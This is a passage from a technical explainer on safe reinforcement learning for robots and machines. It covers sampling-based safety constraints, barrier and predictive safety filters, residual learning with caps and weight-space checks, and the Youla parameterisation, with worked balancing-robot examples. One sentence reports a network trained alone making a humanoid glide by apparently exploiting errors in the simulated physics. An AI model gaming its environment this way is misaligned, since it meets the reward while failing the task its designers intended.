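For most machines, the unknown is a function f(x, u) that gives the next state, apart from noise, for every state and command. A Gaussian process can model this function just as it models the results of different gains. The plausible models are all the functions that stay within a band around the prediction. For the balancing robot, checking the two ends of the range was enough. Here the worst function may lie above the prediction in one state and below it in another, and searching for it is generally intractable.

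Vignola and colleagues replace this search with a finite test. Before learning starts, their program draws M random functions from the Gaussian process. Before each trial, it chooses the controller with the highest predicted reward that satisfies two constraints:

expected cost under sampled model m ≤ d − Δ, for every m from 1 to M

expected total uncertainty along the trial ≥ e

Here d is the cost budget, Δ is a safety margin and e is a minimum amount of exploration.

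The cost constraint works because, if M is large enough, at least one sampled function is probably close to the true one everywhere. A controller that satisfies the constraint on every sample also satisfies it on the close one, even though nobody knows which that is. The margin Δ allows for the remaining difference between that sample and the true function. For the balancing robot, suppose the program draws the factors 1.05, 1.17 and 1.31, and one of them is sure to be within 0.03 of the true factor. The program then tightens the limit on the next lean by 0.03. At a lean of 1, commands from −1.92 to −0.44 meet the tightened limit for all three samples, and all of these commands are safe for the true factor of 1.2.

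After each trial, the program updates the band of plausible functions and clips every sample to it. If the true function lies in the band, clipping never moves a sample farther from the true function. The test therefore becomes less restrictive as data accumulate.

The number of samples that the proof requires can be enormous. For a machine with n state numbers, it is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − exp(−n(B²/2 + φ)))

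where δ is the accepted probability that no sample is close enough, B is a bound on the norm of the model's error, and φ is a positive number that grows as the samples have to be closer. Even without φ, a machine with four state numbers, B = 2 and δ = 0.01 needs nearly 14,000 samples. With B = 3 it needs about 300 million. The norm bound is also the quantity that engineers found so hard to supply for SafeOpt. The margin Δ raises a further difficulty, since it grows with the square of the trial's length. To keep the same margin in a trial twice as long, the closest sample must be four times closer. Vignola and colleagues call their sample count a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice.

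The exploration constraint sets a floor on uncertainty because the program cannot improve its model by repeating behavior it already predicts well. The cost constraint separately keeps the machine safe. Other methods add a bonus for uncertainty to the reward, and engineers must tune its size with care. With a floor, the program explores deliberately only when the safe controller with the highest predicted reward would yield too little new information. If no safe controller reaches the floor, the model is already accurate wherever the machine can safely go, so the program stops exploring and returns the safe controller with the highest predicted reward.

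The guarantee on expected cost holds for the whole run with probability at least 1 − 2δ. Under their assumptions, Vignola and colleagues also prove that the program stops after a finite number of trials and returns a controller whose reward is within a chosen tolerance of the best reachable one. A controller is reachable if a continuous path of controllers, each safe by some margin, connects it to a starting controller. As with SafeOpt, the program may miss better, unreachable controllers.

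#### From theory to a race car

In simulation, the program used 30 sampled models to swing up a pendulum and a pole on a cart. It kept the average cost within the budget in every trial and came close to the best possible reward. A version that applied the budget only to the average model exceeded it in both tasks. However, these runs used a faster sampling method that the proof does not cover, and enforced the constraints through fixed penalties. One of the two alternative sampling methods the team compared slightly exceeded the budget on the cart task.

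The hardware test used a fast remote-controlled car that had to reach a goal behind an obstacle made of tyres. The program sent 60 commands per second. Signals arrived late, so its input also included recent measurements and commands, 45 numbers in all. This is too many for a practical Gaussian process, so the team used five neural networks as the sampled models. They first recorded 25,000 steps (about seven minutes) of real driving with a safe but mediocre controller. Learning then continued for 75 trials. The team repeated the experiment three times.

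The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the tyres, and the budget of 15 allowed light contact. The program improved on the starting controller's reward and stayed within the budget throughout. A version that averaged the cost predictions, instead of requiring all of them to pass, had higher costs during learning. The experiment is good evidence that requiring agreement among several models helps on a real car. It does not test the guarantee, because Vignola and colleagues describe the neural-network version as a heuristic that the theorems do not cover.

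### Filtering one command at a time

The sampling-based method checks a whole controller before a trial. A safety filter works during the trial, changing each command the learner proposes only as much as needed to meet the limits. For the balancing robot at a lean of 1, with a factor between 1.0 and 1.4, the filter would leave a command of −0.7 unchanged and change 0.3 to −0.5, the nearest safe value.

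Many filters use a control barrier function, which Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, describe as a function h(x) that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. A filter could simply forbid h to fall, but then the machine could never move closer to a limit than it already is. The barrier condition is milder:

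rate of change of h ≥ −αh

The machine may reduce its margin h at a rate of at most αh, where α is a positive constant. If it always reduces h as fast as this condition allows, h shrinks like e^(−αt) and never reaches zero.

Suppose the machine moves according to dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u. At each step the filter then solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − proposed u‖²

subject to h′(x)(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x)

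where h′ is the slope of h. The constraint is linear in u and the objective is quadratic, so standard software can solve the problem quickly enough for real-time control.

Limits on position need more care, because a joint can be far from its stop and still be moving too fast to brake. Muraccioli, Cariou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Execution of RL Policies via Acceleration-based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement*, use a condition that includes the speed:

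acceleration ≤ −λ × speed + (λ²/4ζ²) × distance to the stop

With λ = 10 and ζ = 1, a joint that is 0.1 radians from its stop and moving towards it at 0.2 radians per second may still accelerate slightly. At 0.5 radians per second, it must decelerate by at least 2.5 radians per second squared. The filter protects the joint only if the motor can brake that hard.

Guerrier and colleagues see two main weaknesses. The basic method depends on an accurate model, and a suitable function h is hard to design, partly because nobody knows the largest safe set in advance.

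#### Planning an escape

A predictive safety filter avoids the need for a formula for the whole safe set. Before it accepts a command, it looks for a plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere safe. Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, give the basic problem, in which v₀, v₁ and so on are the planned commands and z₀, z₁ and so on are the predicted states:

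minimise ‖proposed u − v₀‖²

subject to:

- z₀ is the current state, and each later state follows from the model
- every planned command and predicted state is within its limits
- the last state, z_N, is in a terminal set

The terminal set is a smaller region, for example around standstill, where a known controller can keep the machine safe. Such a filter lets the car speed up towards the wall as long as it can still plan a full stop in time. The machine carries out only the first command of each plan, and the filter plans again at the next step.

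According to Gronauer and colleagues, Wabersich and Zeilinger proposed the predictive version of this filter for linear systems in 2018 and later extended it to nonlinear ones. Also in 2018, Koller and colleagues used a Gaussian process to predict several steps ahead and correct unsafe commands. In 2019, Cheng and colleagues added barrier functions to reinforcement learning so that it could explore safely in continuous tasks. Such methods often worked only for machines with few state variables and relied on strong assumptions. The 2024 method of Gronauer and colleagues reduced the need for prior knowledge by training several neural networks on data from a safe controller. It had far fewer violations than comparable learning methods, but it eliminated them only when given a rough model of the machine.

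### A filter on a walking humanoid

Muraccioli and colleagues tested a barrier filter on a Unitree H1, a humanoid robot with 19 joints. A neural network that had already learned to walk proposed commands 40 times per second, and the filter ran 400 times per second. One version of the filter kept the motor torques as close as possible to those of the network, while the other did the same for the accelerations. The team counted violations per second on the real robot:

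| Limit | No filter | Filter matching torques | Filter matching accelerations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Joint position | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Joint speed | 1.05 | 0.80 | 1.32 |
| Distance between body parts | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Motor torque | 8.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10.04 | 0.80 | 1.32 |

The better version cut total violations by 92%, but almost all of the improvement came from torque, where a simple cap should work about as well. Joint speed is a harder test because the filter must predict how the robot will respond. Joint-speed violations fell only from 1.05 to 0.80 per second with the better version, and rose with the other.

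In simulation, where the model was nearly exact, both versions removed every violation. The real robot's mass differed from that in its official model by over 8 kilograms, and the team could correct the model only approximately. The filter also estimated outside forces with a delay, which matters most when a foot hits the ground. Muraccioli and colleagues show that if such errors add an unexpected acceleration of up to ε, a joint can exceed its speed limit by up to ε/λ. A larger λ reduces this overshoot, but the filter then acts later and must brake harder.

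This experiment tested a trained controller, and nothing on the robot was learning. A controller that was still learning would propose more unusual commands and visit less familiar states, so the figures do not show how many violations the filter would allow during exploration.

A filter also enforces only the limits its designer specified. In 200 simulated trials with an aggressive speed command, the filtered robot stayed within all of these limits but fell every time. On rough ground, the limits sometimes conflicted, so the filter could not find a command that satisfied them all. The program then either damped the joints or went back to the unfiltered command with capped torques, and the robot was no longer guaranteed to stay within the limits.

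### Building the limits into the learner's commands

Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, take a different approach, called ATACOM, in which the learner chooses only among motions that respect the limits. For each limit k(x) ≤ 0, they add a number μ, the room that is left, so that

k(x) + μ = 0

The pairs of x and μ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the constraint manifold. The limit holds as long as the machine moves along this surface and μ stays positive. The method keeps μ positive by making its allowed rate of change shrink to zero as μ approaches zero. The learner's action selects a direction and speed along the surface, and a formula converts these into a motor command.

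For example, imagine a robot hand at a distance μ from a wall, with a motor that sets its speed directly. With the simplest choice of shrinking rule, the formula is

actual speed = requested speed × μ/√(1 + μ²)

At a distance of 1 from the wall, the hand moves at 71% of the commanded speed. At 0.1 it moves at 10%, and at 0.01 at 1%. The hand never reaches the wall, whatever speed the learner commands. For machines that also drift, for instance under gravity, the formula adds a term that cancels any drift across the limit.

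To use this method, engineers must supply the equations of the machine and smooth formulas for its limits, and the motors must be strong enough to carry out the resulting commands. The method does not require an initial safe controller, a fallback or an optimisation at each step. It looks only one step ahead. In a simulation with ten moving obstacles, each up to as fast as the robot, the robot reached its goal without a collision in only 90% of runs, even with exact data on how the obstacles were moving. In the failed runs, the robot was still within its limits when it entered a state from which no command could prevent a collision, because obstacles were closing in from several sides.

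Unlike the humanoid test, the main hardware experiment involved learning. A seven-jointed KUKA arm had to hit an air hockey puck into a goal without striking the table or exceeding its joint limits. A controller trained in simulation scored in 87% of attempts there but in only 12% on the real table. After 3,000 more episodes on the real robot, which took about 24 hours, it scored in 71%. A conventional planning program scored in 30%, but hit the puck harder. The largest constraint violation in the evaluations was close to zero. After the first 500 episodes, however, the controller was worse than at the start, because its estimates of future reward still reflected the simulator.

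### What filtering does to learning

A filter that often overrides the learner also changes what the learner can find out. At a lean of 1, the balancing robot's filter replaces proposals of 0.3, 0 and −0.4 with −0.5. All three proposals therefore lead to the same next lean and reward, so the learner has no reason to prefer −0.4, although it is much closer to being safe. If engineers later remove the filter, the learner may still propose 0.3, which would make the robot fall.

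One remedy is to tell the learning algorithm how the executed command depends on the proposed one. With a barrier filter, this requires differentiating through an optimisation problem, which is possible but slow. ATACOM has an explicit formula whose derivative is easy to compute, though in a simulated drone task this saved only seven minutes in a five-hour training run.

ATACOM slows the machine near a limit, whether it is moving towards the limit or away from it. In the example, a hand that is 0.01 from the wall retreats at only 1% of the requested speed. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Magliano, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that this hampers exploration, especially early in training. The paper's version slows only motions towards a limit. In simulated air hockey and drone tasks, the learner improved faster and usually performed better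 by the end, while violations stayed close to zero.

*Safe-Support Q-Learning* (Lim, Jeong and Lee, 2026) avoids overriding. The program gathers data with a controller that is random enough to explore but, by assumption, never leaves the safe set. For the balancing robot, this could be u = −0.7x plus a random number between −0.4 and 0.4, which keeps the lean within 1 from any permitted start. The program then learns a better controller from these data and penalises it for straying from the original controller's behaviour. The penalty discourages unsafe commands but does not rule them out, so the new controller may still need a check before it runs on a machine.

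Whether safety limits reduce final performance depends largely on the task. Magliano and colleagues compared their method with unrestricted learning in simulation. In the drone task and one version of the air hockey task, the unrestricted learner ended with higher performance, but its final controller still broke the limits. In another version of air hockey, the best behaviour was already safe, so the limits had little effect on final performance. On the full seven-jointed arm, the restricted learner learned the task and the unrestricted one did not. For controllers that are already trained, Muraccioli and colleagues found that their filter caused no measurable loss of performance on a real robot arm as long as the arm's motion stayed clear of the limits.

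The size of the safety margin also matters. Liu and colleagues tried several settings in a simple task where a robot had to go around an obstacle. None of them led to a collision during training, but with the most cautious one the robot moved too slowly to reach its goal in time.

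## Adding a learned correction to a fixed controller

In the simplest form of controller-based reinforcement learning, the program leaves the engineers' controller unchanged and learns a second command to add to it:

u = fixed(x) + learned(x)

The learned correction is called the residual, and the method is called residual reinforcement learning. The residual starts at or near zero, so the machine at first behaves much as the engineers intended. Johannink and colleagues proposed the method in 2018 for factory work, where standard equations describe a robot arm's motion well but contact and friction poorly. The fixed controller moves the arm to the right place, and the residual handles the arm's contact with objects.

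Each step of training goes as follows:

1. Measure the state and compute the fixed controller's command.
2. Compute the correction and add a random number to it for exploration.
3. Send the sum to the machine, then record the next state and the reward.
4. Store the correction with its result, and use a sample of stored steps to improve the correction.

The program stores only the correction, not the total command. The learning algorithm therefore treats the fixed controller as part of the machine, so any standard algorithm will work.

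This also explains why the method needs less data than learning from scratch. If a program had to control the balancing robot alone, most of its early data would come from falls. The fixed controller, u = −0.7x, already returns the robot towards upright, so the program only has to learn how to balance it better.

### Blocks and plugs

Johannink and colleagues tested the method on a real seven-jointed Sawyer arm, which had to lower a block into the gap between two standing blocks without moving them or tipping them over. When the standing blocks were straight, the hand-made controller and the combined one both succeeded in all 20 trials. The team then randomly turned each standing block 20 degrees in either direction or left it straight. The hand-made controller succeeded in 2 of these 20 trials and the combined one in 15. The arm had learned to nudge the standing blocks into line before inserting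 the third, a movement that is hard to program by hand.

Training took about 8,000 samples, or three hours on the real arm. On the same task, a program without the hand-made controller learned more slowly and performed worse at the end. It also had to explore a wider range of states, which the team considered potentially dangerous on hardware. In an easier version, where the side blocks could not move, the team used a controller trained in simulation as the fixed part, and the real arm learned the task in under 1,000 steps.

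The experiment measured success at the task but did not count violations of a safety limit. The arm's low-level motor control was also deliberately soft and tolerant of contact, which probably made many mistakes harmless.

A learned correction can also make a working controller worse. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, trained a real arm to push electrical plugs into their sockets. The fixed controller simply moved the plug towards the known position of the socket. The table gives its success rate over 25 attempts, alone and with corrections that two different algorithms learned from camera images:

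| Plug | Fixed controller alone | With correction, algorithm SAC | With correction, algorithm TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| D-Sub | 100% | 100% | 52% |
| Model-E (hardest) | 52% | 100% | 0% |

SAC adjusts the randomness of its exploration during training, while TD3 adds random noise from a separate source. The learned correction made a mediocre controller reliable when trained with SAC. When trained with TD3, it made that same controller useless and halved the success rate of another that had never failed. A good fixed controller therefore does not guarantee a minimum level of performance once the correction is active.

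### Is the sum safe if the fixed controller is safe?

The same is true of safety. Suppose the balancing robot's program learns the correction 0.6x. At every lean, this is smaller than the fixed command of −0.7x, so it may look harmless. But the total command is −0.1x, and

next x = 1.2x − 0.7x + 0.6x + w = 1.1x + w

The lean now grows by a tenth per step. A robot that starts at 0.5 hits the floor at the eighth step, even without a disturbance. The correction has lowered the controller's gain from 0.7 to 0.1, below the safe minimum of 0.3.

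Johannink and colleagues noted that a well-designed fixed controller reliably reduces the arm's positioning error if one ignores the learned correction, but the correction can't be ignored during learning. Engineers can limit the damage it can do mainly by capping it, checking every change to it, or filtering the total command.

### Capping the correction

Suppose the program may add any correction between −c and c. If the true factor is a and the fixed gain is k, a robot within its limit satisfies

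|next x| ≤ |a − k| + c + 0.1

The right-hand side stays at or below 1 if

c ≤ 0.9 − |a − k|

With a = 1.2 and k = 0.7, the largest safe cap is 0.4. The guarantee holds for every correction within this cap, including the output of an untrained network or one with a programming error. The program needs no further checks during learning. The harmful correction 0.6x becomes safe because, at a lean of 1, the cap reduces it from 0.6 to 0.4.

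The cap also excludes many good commands. At a lean of 1, it allows total commands from −1.1 to −0.3, although all commands from −2.1 to −0.3 are safe. The cap allows the command −1.2x, which would cancel the lean completely, only when the lean is at most 0.8.

The calculation assumes a factor of 1.2. If the true factor is 1.4, one sixth higher, the largest safe cap halves from 0.4 to 0.2. With the cap still at 0.4, the worst corrections and disturbances would take an upright robot to leans of 0.5, 0.85 and 1.095, so it would fall at the third step. An engineer who is unsure of the factor must calculate the cap for the worst plausible value.

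For complicated machines, engineers often have no such formula and choose the cap by judgement. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues, 2026) proposes a capped correction for an industrial arm whose base controller is itself a neural network that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. A fixed layer of limits would check the sum of the controller's output and the correction. The base controller placed a cube in a container in 28 of 50 trials, but the team has not yet reported any learning with the correction. The cap keeps the arm close to the base controller's behaviour, but that controller has no proof of safety, so protection depends mainly on the layer of limits.

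### Checking every change to the correction

A cap treats all corrections of the same size alike, whether they help or harm. In December 2025, Cao, Borrelli and Joa (2025), in *Constrained Policy Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, proposed restricting the weights of the network instead, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The last layer of their network starts at zero, so the first combined controller is identical to the safe one. Each training step then works like this:

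1. Compute the change in weights that ordinary learning would make.
2. Run the changed controller through a set of test scenarios and score how close it comes to breaking each limit.
3. Use these scores and those of recent changes to estimate which nearby weights are safe.
4. Move to the weights in the estimated safe region that are closest to the proposed ones, among combinations of recent changes.
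5. Test the resulting controller. If it fails, estimate more cautiously and repeat from step 4.

Let g(θ) be the safety score of a controller with weights θ, where zero or less means safe. For a change Δ in the weights, the estimate in step 3 uses the bound

g(θ + Δ) ≤ g(θ) + slope × Δ + (ℓ/2) × |Δ|²

The number ℓ limits how quickly the slope can change. The program works without a formula for the slope by using the scores of controllers it has already tested. The size of the calculation in step 4 depends on the number of stored changes and safety scores, not on the number of weights, so it stays manageable for a large network.

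For the balancing robot, let the correction be θx, with a single weight θ that starts at 0. The safety score is

g(θ) = |0.5 + θ| + 0.1 − 1

which is −0.4 at the start. Suppose ordinary learning proposes θ = 0.6. The test gives a score of 0.2, so this controller is unsafe. With ℓ = 1, the method reduces the change to θ = 0.28. The lean then shrinks by a factor of 0.78 per step, apart from the disturbance, and the robot is safe. Later steps can move closer to the true limit of 0.4.

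If the program starts from a safe controller and accepts only changes that pass the tests, then every controller it keeps is safe in the tested scenarios. But it also has to test the controllers it rejects. In the example, running 0.6 showed that it was unsafe, and on a real robot that test could end in a fall. The tests should therefore be run in a simulator, which means the guarantee depends on how accurately the simulator models the robot and its surroundings.

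The choice of scenarios matters too. Cao and colleagues use a selected set of dangerous situations as a practical substitute for checking every state, and leave how best to select them to future work. They also acknowledge that ℓ is hard to calculate for a neural network, so their program estimates it from recent changes. A bad estimate is less serious than a wrong slope bound in SafeOpt, because step 5 catches it before the program adopts the new weights.

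The team tested the method on a curve-fitting problem and on a simulated mass that a motor pushes along a line. In the second test, the program had to imitate a deliberately harmful expert. Its behaviour became more like the expert's, but it could still reach the target from the states where the safe controller could. The expert failed from a large share of those states. Nobody has yet shown that the method works on a robot. It can also be slow to improve a controller, since it reduces unsafe changes but does not search for new, safer directions.

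### Filtering the sum, and the 70% figure

A safety filter can instead check the total command at each step, as in the previous section. How often it intervenes matters, because a filter that constantly overrides the command is effectively part of the controller. In *Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory*, Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026) mention that the filter in one of their earlier designs was active about 70% of the time on a complex arm, which they describe as a problem of scale.

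The figure comes from their companion paper, *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026), which gives a different explanation. All of its experiments took place in simulation, and the filter's activity varied widely:

| Simulated arm | Start of training | Steps with filter active |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two joints, no friction or payload | From scratch | About 9% |
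| Seven joints | From scratch | 36% |
| Seven joints | From a partly trained version | About 70% |

The 70% figure applies only to the runs that resumed from a partly trained version. Nine training variants, most with different rewards, all ended near this level. When the experimenters resumed training with the same reward as in the 36% run, the filter was active in 71% of steps. The starting point therefore accounts for about half of the reported figure. The rest may reflect the arm's complexity, but the two-joint and seven-joint experiments also differed in their fixed controllers and training settings.

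The starting point matters because this filter is partly learned. It uses a Lyapunov function, a measure of the distance from the desired motion, and permits only commands that make this measure shrink fast enough. A neural network learns the function alongside the correction, from data that the current controller produces. Once the function has adapted to one controller, the filter resists changes to that controller, even improvements. Cirrincione and Fagiolini therefore recommend training the function from scratch whenever the reward or the task changes.

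The filter also caused a more serious problem. On a two-joint arm with friction, the program could add up to 10 newton metres of torque to the command of an established adaptive controller. The average tracking error depended heavily on the load the arm was carrying:

| Load | Error of fixed controller (radians) | Error with correction and filter (radians) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 kg | 0.50 | 22.10 |
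| 0.4 kg | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| 0.8 kg | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 1.5 kg | 0.69 | 0.88 |

At 0.4 kilograms, near the centre of the training data, the error fell by more than half. In a separate evaluation, it fell by 41%. At the heavier loads, the arm did worse than with the fixed controller alone. With no load, it lost control, and its average error was about three and a half full turns.

The filter contributed to this failure. Its formula divides by a number that measures how strongly the motors can influence the Lyapunov function. Near some states this number is almost zero, so a small adjustment becomes a very large torque. The cap of 10 newton metres did not limit this torque, because it applied only to the learned correction and the filter acted afterwards. Switching off the filter near these states reduced the instability but did not remove it, so the learned correction probably also contributed.

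The stability proof allows for model error by adding a safety margin to the filter. In the experiments, the version with this margin tracked worse than the fixed controller. The version with the 41% improvement had no margin, so its guarantee requires an exact model and conditions on the states where the motors do not influence the Lyapunov function.

### Correcting a predictive controller on a humanoid

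The fixed controller can itself be quite sophisticated. Model predictive control uses equations of motion to plan a short stretch of movement and keeps replanning, as a predictive safety filter does. Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Residual MPC*, combined such a controller with a learned correction on the MIT Humanoid, a 25-kilogram walking robot. Both parts ran 100 times per second, and the total torque was

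torque = planned torque + 0.1 × learned torque

The correction was not zero at the start, even though the network's weights were. The network's outputs set target positions for the joints relative to a default pose, so an output of zero still pulled the legs towards that pose. The factor of 0.1 kept this initial pull small, but it does not cap the correction, since a network can offset it with a larger output.

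All the training took place in simulation, on up to 2,048 virtual robots at once. The combined controller needed fewer samples than a network trained alone with the same rewards. But each update took about eight times as long, because the program had to solve a planning problem for every virtual robot at every step. A thousand updates took three to four hours, compared with half an hour for the network alone.

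The network that learned alone reached similar speeds by making the robot vibrate its ankles and glide across the floor, probably exploiting errors in the simulated physics, whereas the combined controller took recognisable steps. In simulation, the combined controller also extended the robot's range of forward speeds by about 78% over the predictive controller alone. During fast turns, the predictive controller made the knees collide, and the correction learned to avoid this by raising the body and changing the swing of the legs.

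The team then ran the trained controller on the real robot, which walked forwards and sideways and turned. They limited these tests for fear of serious damage, and did not test for knee collisions in fast turns. The tests therefore do not show whether the combination prevents collisions on the real robot.

Jeon and colleagues found that the learned correction generally opposed the predictive controller's commands rather than making small refinements to them. Just before a foot touched the ground, it pushed in almost exactly the opposite direction. This seems to have made the robot better at coping with uneven ground and badly timed steps. It also means that a safety analysis of the predictive controller would mostly not apply to the combined one.

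### When the fixed controller is poor

If the fixed controller is poor, the correction has to undo some of its commands before it can improve on them. This can work well if the size of the correction isn't capped. Johannink and colleagues added a constant error to the commands of their hand-made controller. In simulation, the hand-made controller's performance fell steeply as the error grew, while that of the combined controller stayed about the same. Training on the real arm also proceeded without major trouble.

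A cap makes such repairs harder. Suppose a miscalibrated sensor turns the balancing robot's controller into u = −0.7x + 0.3. Without disturbances, the robot settles at a lean of 0.6. The robot is still safe, but the error uses up most of the safety margin and lowers the largest safe cap from 0.4 to 0.1. A full repair needs a correction of −0.3, but this cap permits only −0.1, so the robot still settles at a lean of 0.4. An engineer who does not know about the error might keep the old cap of 0.4, and the robot could then fall.

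A low gain has a similar effect:

| Fixed gain | Largest safe cap if the factor is 1.2 | Largest safe cap if the factor may be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 0 | None, as the fixed controller itself may be unsafe |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A controller that is only just safe has the most to gain from a learned correction but leaves no room for one. The room is largest with the best controller in the table, which needs the correction least.

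One way around this is to learn in rounds. Suppose the fixed gain is 0.4, which allows a cap of 0.1. The program could learn the correction −0.1x, and the engineer could then add it to the fixed controller. The new gain of 0.5 allows a cap of 0.2, so the next round can raise the gain to 0.7, and the round after that can raise it to 1.1. The engineer must calculate the new cap before each round, which is easy for a single gain but hard if the correction is a large neural network.

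Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026), in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, used rounds of this kind to tune the control unit of a diesel engine. Engineers normally fill in the tables in such units by hand, including one that gives the desired amount of air for each combination of engine speed and injected fuel. The team started with a deliberately poor version of this table and had a neural network add small corrections to its values. After each round, they wrote the corrections into the table and trained a new network on the updated table. The finished control unit contains only a table, which engineers can inspect. Entries for conditions that rarely occurred in training remain almost unchanged.

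The control unit was real, but the engine and the car were simulated, so a bad correction could not damage anything. Five rounds gave the program 295 hours of simulated driving. The paper gives the total training time as 116 hours in one place and 411 hours in another. The best network scored −570.6 on the team's reward, slightly better than the −574.9 of the manufacturer's calibration. With the network, the simulated engine emitted less nitrogen oxide but more soot. The manufacturer had not tuned its calibration for this reward, so the two results are best treated as roughly equal.

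The team kept the corrections small for safety and left engine stability out of the reward because they considered stalls unlikely with small changes, though they did not prove stalls impossible. They also warn that small corrections can leave the program stuck at a setting where every small change lowers the reward, even though a large change would raise it. They attribute the fluctuation in reward that began in the last two rounds to this problem. They suggest varying the size of the permitted corrections, but on a real engine a larger correction would need its own safety check.

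## Learning only among controllers that keep the machine stable

The correction 0.6x made the balancing robot unstable because a larger lean produced a larger correction, which produced a larger lean. In the 1970s, control theorists found they could break this loop by keeping the engineers' controller and adding a correction computed only from the part of the motion that a model failed to predict. If the model is exact, the added correction cannot influence its own input, so any stable correction leaves the machine stable. A learning program can then search among such corrections without checking the machine's stability.

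Control theorists call this the Youla or Youla–Kučera parameterisation, after two researchers who worked on it at about the same time. Barbara and colleagues trace its first use in reinforcement learning to 2011, with linear controllers, whose commands are weighted sums of present and past measurements.

### Responding to surprises

After each step, the balancing robot's program knows the old lean, the command it sent and the new lean. It can therefore calculate how far the robot ended up from where the model said it would:

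surprise = x − 1.2 × previous x − previous u

If the factor 1.2 is exact, the surprise equals the last disturbance. The program multiplies it by an adjustable number q and adds the result to the usual command:

u = −0.7x + q × surprise

Substituting this into the robot's equation gives

next x = 0.5x + w + q × previous w

The new term changes how strongly each disturbance affects the robot one step later. The lean still halves at each step whatever the value of q, so every q keeps the robot stable.

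To find the best one, suppose the disturbances are independent random draws with variance V. The variance of the lean then settles at

V × (1 + (0.5 + q)²/0.75)

Without the correction, at q = 0, the variance is 1.33V. Its lowest value is V, at q = −0.5, so the correction can cut the variance by a quarter. No controller can do better, because each new disturbance arrives after the program has chosen its command. The variance is a parabola in q, so a program that keeps adjusting q to lower the variance will reach the minimum.

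### Every stabilising linear controller has this form

A program can also respond to older surprises. If s₀ is the latest surprise, s₁ the one before it, and so on, the command becomes

u = −0.7x + q₀s₀ + q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + …

The weights q₀, q₁, q₂ and so on make up the Youla parameter. The parameter is stable if the absolute values of its weights have a finite sum, which requires the weights to approach zero.

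For example, the controller u = −kx corresponds to the weights

qⱼ = (0.7 − k)(1.2 − k)ʲ

With k = 1, the weights are −0.3, −0.06, −0.012 and so on, and they shrink toward zero. The harmful correction 0.6x produced a total gain of k = 0.1, for which the weights are 0.6, 0.66, 0.73 and so on. These grow without limit, so a search over stable parameters can never select that controller.

The same holds for linear machines in general. *No Spurious Local Minima in Full-Order Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2026) restates the result that a modified controller stabilises the machine if and only if its Youla parameter is stable, and that every stabilising linear controller has such a parameter. A search over stable Youla parameters therefore covers exactly the stabilising linear controllers.

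Most machines have states that their sensors do not measure. A cart that balances a pole may measure its position and the pole's angle but not their speeds. The program then runs an observer, a copy of the model that estimates the full state and corrects itself with each measurement y:

next estimate = A × estimate + Bu + L × surprise

u = −K × estimate + Q(surprise)

surprise = y − C × estimate

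The matrices A, B and C come from the model. The engineer chooses K so that the controller is stable and L so that the estimate converges on the true state. Q is the learned response. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021), in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*, show why this works. The error of the estimate follows

next error = (A − LC) × error + disturbances

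The command u does not appear in this equation, because it moves the machine and the model's copy by the same amount. Disturbances cause surprises, and surprises cause corrections that move the machine, but the corrections do not affect later surprises.

Any stable Q keeps the machine stable, so a program can generate one directly. In *Generative design of stabilizing controllers with diffusion models*, Cercola, Materassi and Formentin (2025) trained a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce Youla parameters from a description of a machine and the desired performance. They report that it reliably met performance targets on simulated machines that were not in its training data. All of those machines were already stable and had one input and one output.

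### When the model is wrong

Suppose the robot's true factor is 1.4, but the program still uses 1.2. The surprise now contains a fifth of the previous lean as well as the disturbance, and the robot follows

next x = 0.7x + 0.2q × previous x + w + q × previous w

The correction has started to feed on its own effects again. The robot is stable only for q between −5 and 1.5. At q = 2, the lean eventually grows by about 7% per step. The table gives the variance of the lean as a multiple of V:

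| q | Model exact | True factor 1.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| −0.5 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 16.7 |
| 2 | 9.33 | Grows without limit |

The best correction for the exact model still works well here and helps more than before. The search is dangerous, though, because a program that treats every q as stable may try q = 2 early on, and the calculation with the wrong factor won't reveal the instability. The engineer must therefore estimate the largest plausible model error and limit q before learning starts.

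A common way to set the limit is the small-gain condition, which requires a signal to shrink as it travels around the loop. For the robot, a correction can build up in the lean to at most 1/(1 − 0.7) = 3.3 times its size, and a fifth of that returns as a surprise. The loop therefore multiplies a signal by at most 0.67|q|, so the condition requires q to be between −1.5 and 1.5. The upper limit is the true one, but many values of q below −1.5 are also stable.

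If the correction acts on the lean itself, as in ordinary residual learning, the same condition allows weights only up to 0.3. A correction that responds to surprises can have weights five times as large, because only a fifth of the lean feeds back.

### Stable, but outside the limit

As with the gain of 0.25 earlier, stability does not keep the robot within its limit, even if the model is exact. With q = 10, a steady push of 0.1 takes an upright robot to a lean of 0.1 after one step. At the next step, the correction adds 1, the lean reaches 1.15, and the robot hits the floor.

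The engineer needs a second calculation to keep the robot within its limit. With an exact model, a surprise is at most 0.1, so the correction is at most 0.1|q|. As in residual learning with a cap, the robot stays within its limit for any correction up to 0.4, so any q between −4 and 4 is safe. This calculation depends on the size of the disturbances and the position of the floor, neither of which affects stability.

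### Neural networks as the response

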